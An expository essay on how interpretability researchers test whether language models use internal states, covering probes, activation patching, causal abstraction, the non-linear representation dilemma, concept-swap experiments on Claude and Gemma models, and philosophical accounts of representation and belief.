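To find out whether a network has a state for something, researchers often begin with a probe. This is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and predicts, for example, whether the network is processing a statement about dogs or one about fish. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, the activity contains information about the animal, but the network may not use it. A network that adds three numbers could have a unit that holds a copy of the first number but has no connection to anything later in the network. A probe can read the number from this unit perfectly, but changing the unit never changes the network's answer.

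Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that an internal state *R* carries about a feature *z* as

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*z*).

*H*(*R*) is our uncertainty about *R*, and *H*(*R*|*z*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *z*. If the first number is equally likely to be any of eight values, the unconnected unit carries three bits of information about it, and no unit that the network uses could carry more. In large networks, a probe may also succeed by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports a proof by Gröger and colleagues that bigger models have more chance correlations between their activity and whatever property an investigator is looking for.

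To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studies models that answer questions with four linked steps, such as "Who taught the neighbour of the boss of Anna's friend?" It trains a probe for each step to see whether the person at that step can be read from the model's activity. It then tests for use by measuring how much the answer depends on each step, with pairs of questions that differ in the person at that step and match at the others.

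### Copying a partial sum

Suppose we think the network that adds three numbers adds the first two, stores the sum in a certain group of units, and then adds the third. We can test this as follows.

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on a donor input, 4, 5, 6, and record the activity of the group of units. If we are right, this activity stands for 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the group's activity with the recorded activity and leave everything else alone.
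4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, or activation patching. It keeps the units working, in a state that a real input produces, whereas a lesion would silence them.

An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in the donor input is 3 more than the number it corresponds to, so the output would be 12 whichever two numbers the network added first. A donor input of 2, 7, 5 separates the possibilities:

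| What the copied state holds | Output with donor 4, 5, 6 | Output with donor 2, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **first + second number** | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| **second + third number** | 11 + 1 = 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| **first + third number** | 10 + 2 = 12 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| **all three numbers** | 15 | 14 |
| **nothing the network uses** | 6 | 6 |

The two donors have the same partial sum, so if we are right, the states recorded from them should be interchangeable, even if the activity differs in detail. If we keep the recorded state and change the third number to 8, the output should be 17, and if we change it to 0, the output should be 9. Each swap fills in one cell of the profile of the state that stands for 9.

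With three whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ways to pair a main input with a donor, so researchers usually test a sample. They report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the output matches the prediction. Like other averages over a profile, it does not show which swaps fail. An accuracy of 90 per cent could come from scattered errors or from a network that always fails when the third number is 0.

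### Causal abstraction

The prediction of 12 depended on a hypothesis about the whole computation, including what happens to the partial sum afterwards. The theory of causal abstraction states what it takes for such a hypothesis to be true of a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the main requirement as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

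*L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates each intervention *i* on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The equation requires two procedures to give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, run it and translate its final state. In the other, we make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that. If the results match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it leaves out many of the network's details but correctly predicts the effects of the interventions.

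In the simplest case, each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units. But the partial sum may not have units of its own. Suppose one unit holds the partial sum plus twice the third number, another holds the third number, and the output is the first unit minus the second. On 1, 2, 3 the units are at 9 and 3, and on the donor run, 4, 5, 6, they are at 21 and 6. Copying the first unit from the donor run gives 21 − 3 = 18, and copying the second gives 9 − 6 = 3. To replace only the partial sum, we have to translate the units' activity into a partial sum and a third number, change the partial sum from 3 to 9, and translate back. The units are then at 15 and 3, and the output is 12.

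Networks that learn for themselves often need such a translation. In a task that David Premack introduced in 1983, the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and other colleagues trained networks on this task and looked for an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. They couldn't match the algorithm's steps to separate groups of units, but they could after rotating the space of activity, that is, describing it by new directions instead of by single units. Geiger and colleagues therefore propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after a suitable translation. This builds on Chalmers's account of implementation but drops the requirement of distinct regions, which he suspected was too strict.

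They also connect causal role with content. Suppose a child judges two shapes and two faces, and one variable in the algorithm records whether the faces have the same expression. If we assume that the inputs and the final verdict already have content, we can say that the variable represents sameness of expression because of its place between them. Whatever the variable corresponds to in the child's brain would inherit that content. This doesn't commit them to the view that content is only causal role.

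Mistakes are harder to accommodate. If a network treats one unequal pair as equal, we may want to say it misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm that includes the mistake would fit the network better than the correct one, and by that algorithm's standard the network has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer the correct algorithm because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. Both reasons depend on more than the state's current causal role.

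### Translations that fit any algorithm

A swap can succeed because of a computation performed by our translation rather than by the network. Suppose part P of a network holds the sum of the first two numbers, part Q holds the sum of all three, and the network outputs Q, with nothing reading P. We could still translate the two parts into a partial sum, P, and a third number, Q − P. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, both are 3. If we change the partial sum to 9 and translate back, P becomes 9 and Q becomes 12, so the output is 12. The same swap would succeed for every pair of inputs. But the output changes because our translation adds 9 and 3 and writes the result to Q.

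Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the matching task with the same structure. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because anyone who knows the translation can use it to control the circuit. But they doubt that we should explain the circuit's success by saying that it uses the algorithm.

With no limit on translations, the problem becomes general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps of the kind described here, if five conditions hold:

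- The possible inputs can be numbered off in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- For every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, each input leaves its own pattern of activity, so a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the inputs from the patterns, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and set the activity so that the network gives that answer. The result resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, but it applies even if we require systems to have separate parts and inputs, which was supposed to block Putnam's argument.

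Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. In one task, Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the right name. With a non-linear translation, swaps succeeded perfectly in untrained models of every size, which still had random weights. Non-linear translations could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A random network can't complete the sentence, but its internal states differ between sentences, and the translation can use those differences to match the network to the algorithm.

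The obvious restriction is to allow only linear translations, which treat each variable as a direction or set of directions. In the largest model, the success of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while a powerful non-linear translation was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't justify the preference for linearity formally. Some small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols in a way that is clearly not linear, although Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained language model. Linearity doesn't exclude the translation of P and Q either, since that uses only subtraction. (Allowing only rotations would.)

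Researchers could instead count a translation's complexity against it, but they have not agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. They argued for years about the same issue with probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task itself rather than find the answer in the network. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) see a similar danger in matching networks to logic. Without some principle for the matching, every network would count as representing all possible knowledge. They require that the match fit the data and that the network benefit from the knowledge.

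It is better to require the translation to work on cases outside those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names. It worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with other names, so the test cases have to differ from the training cases in the respects that the hypothesis claims to cover. Geiger and colleagues also emphasise generalisation, because we usually want to explain more than the behaviour we have already seen. If a child who has judged shapes and faces can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the matching algorithm implies that she can do the task with arrows too, and a profile likewise includes combinations that nobody has tried.

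Generalisation alone would not exclude the translation of P and Q, because that translation works for all numbers. To exclude it, we also have to change P by itself and see whether anything later is affected.

### Texas, spiders and France

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. A reader's review of the paper describes its best-known swap. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for "Dallas" and then for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

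*MicroLens* (2026) reports a similar result for Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from about the sixth layer. It reached the last word of the prompt at layer 23, three layers before "Austin" appeared there. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". The same swap elsewhere made the model name a state instead of its capital.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested many such swaps in larger Anthropic models. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, next or later, on average over a thousand texts. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how far the activity extended in each word's direction, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activity unchanged. They made these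 swaps at every token and over a range of layers. This isn't strictly an interchange intervention, because it doesn't copy a state from another run.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally leads to "8". Swapping the model's internal direction for "spider" with another animal's changed its top answer to "6". On 50 prompts with one unspoken step, swaps to a randomly chosen alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already have contained a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the unspoken step had to happen earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses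 "spider" before it computes "8".

Most of these tests combine a state with only one question, but a further experiment comes closer to sampling a profile. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each one for China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The model's top answer was correct for the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. The swap worked most often for countries and least often for number words.

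The experiment is fairly good evidence that the model uses one state for France in answering several questions, although a success rate of 40 per cent is far from a complete profile. A swap that merely disrupted the model would rarely make it give the right answer about a different country. A single change to the machine that imitated Aunt Bubbles could not have this effect on several answers.

### Misleading swaps

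The same state can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without mentioning the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question:

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Name the language** | Spanish | French |
| **Name a famous author in the language** | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
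| **Give the word for "hello"** | Hola | Bonjour |
| **Name the currency before the euro** | peseta | franc |
| **Continue the passage** | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
| **Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language** | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in all these tasks, so a probe would not have revealed the difference. The model must use information about Spanish other than the swapped state to continue the passage. The swapped state combines with many questions, much as Stich thought beliefs do, while the information that guides the continuation is more like the stored grammar rules he called subdoxastic.

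Sometimes a state becomes readable only when a task requires it. The model could break lines at the right width without any number being readable in these directions, and swapping numbers had no effect on where it broke them. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did become readable, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. A failed swap is therefore hard to interpret. Swapping number words may have worked poorly in the earlier experiment because the model handles small numbers in some other way, or because the directions for those words don't match the representation it uses.

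Backup mechanisms can also make a swap test fail. Suppose the network that adds three numbers keeps the partial sum in two places and uses their average. Copying 9 into one of them gives an average of 6 and an output of 9, which matches neither the original output of 6 nor the predicted 12. Or suppose the network uses the backup only when the main copy is silent. Swapping the main copy then gives 12, as predicted, but swapping the backup leaves the output at 6, as if the network never used it. We would discover the backup only by silencing the main copy and swapping the backup at the same time, so swaps, like lesions, have to be tried in combination.

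A network can also undo an experimenter's change or pass it along by an unexpected route. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 prompts to compare two parts of the activity that represented an unspoken step. One part lay along a few of the word directions and accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder worked in 28 per cent. That figure fell to 6 per cent when they also held the word directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the new concept back into those directions. A probe that relied on the remainder could therefore have been very accurate while revealing little about what produces the answer.

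Swaps can also create states that never occur naturally. In an ordinary interchange intervention, each piece comes from a real run, but the pieces may not belong together. After we copy in the partial sum 9, other units may still encode that the first two numbers were 1 and 2, and later units may respond to this mismatch in ways they otherwise never would. We have even less assurance that the state is natural when we exchange amounts along two directions, since there may be no input that would produce the resulting activity. In the experiment with France, doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. The higher figure may not be better evidence about how the model normally works, because a stronger swap may take the model further from its usual states.

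### Conditions for representation and belief

Engineers use "representation" for almost any internal encoding. William Ramsey complained in 2017 that, used this way, the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman tries to give the word more content with four conditions that are together sufficient, though he doesn't claim that they are necessary. An internal state represents a feature if:

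- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, so that small changes in circumstances make little difference;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the printing works. It doesn't represent the ink to a visitor who uses it to find her way, because nothing she does with it is related to ink. For Yetman, the behaviour doesn't have to succeed. Someone who holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. The same representation can contribute to success or failure, depending on how it is used.

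A probe tests only the first of these conditions. Swaps address the second and fourth, and swaps across many questions begin to address the third. By this standard, there is a good case that the model's state for France is a representation. Geiger and colleagues use a similar list, taken from earlier work by Harding, that also includes the possibility of misrepresentation. This is harder to test because a swap shows what a state leads to, but an investigator also needs a standard for judging that result wrong.

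Landau and Keren think that current evidence doesn't establish representation in the philosophers' sense. They criticize the claim, based on similar patterns of activity in different models, that large models are converging on a single picture of reality. They object that correlation can't settle what a state is about, since the state may also correlate with intermediate causes and with things that trigger it by mistake, such as a cow that looks like a horse on a dark night. Swapping states partly answers this objection because it shows how the rest of the system uses a state, and Landau and Keren recommend studying that use.

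Swaps don't fully settle what an internal state represents. The state for Texas could be about Texas, the word "Texas", or the kind of text in which that word occurs. Replacing it with the state for California would lead to "Sacramento" in all three cases, so the swap can't distinguish between them. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

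Some philosophers would settle the matter by looking at a state's history. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from evolution or a similar process. A difficulty for these theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created when lightning strikes a swamp. Since he has no history, his states would represent nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the moment of Swampman's creation, but thinks his states could gain content as he learned from feedback. Language models have also learned from feedback, but much of their training consists of predicting text. One could therefore argue that the function of the Texas state is to help predict text about Texas, which leaves the sceptic's question open.

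Even if the state represents Texas, it isn't a belief, just as a direction that represents the Golden Gate Bridge isn't one. The swap from "spider" to "ant" doesn't reveal a belief either. The model may have answered "6" because it briefly represented ants as spinning webs, or because it stopped using the information about webs and gave the number of legs an ant has. These swaps also change activity that lasts only while the model processes a particular text, whereas beliefs last much longer, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon pointed out. To test for a lasting belief that Dallas is in Texas, researchers would probably have to change the model's weights. They could then check whether its answers about the capital, governor and taxes of Dallas's state all changed to match the edit, while its answers about Houston stayed the same.
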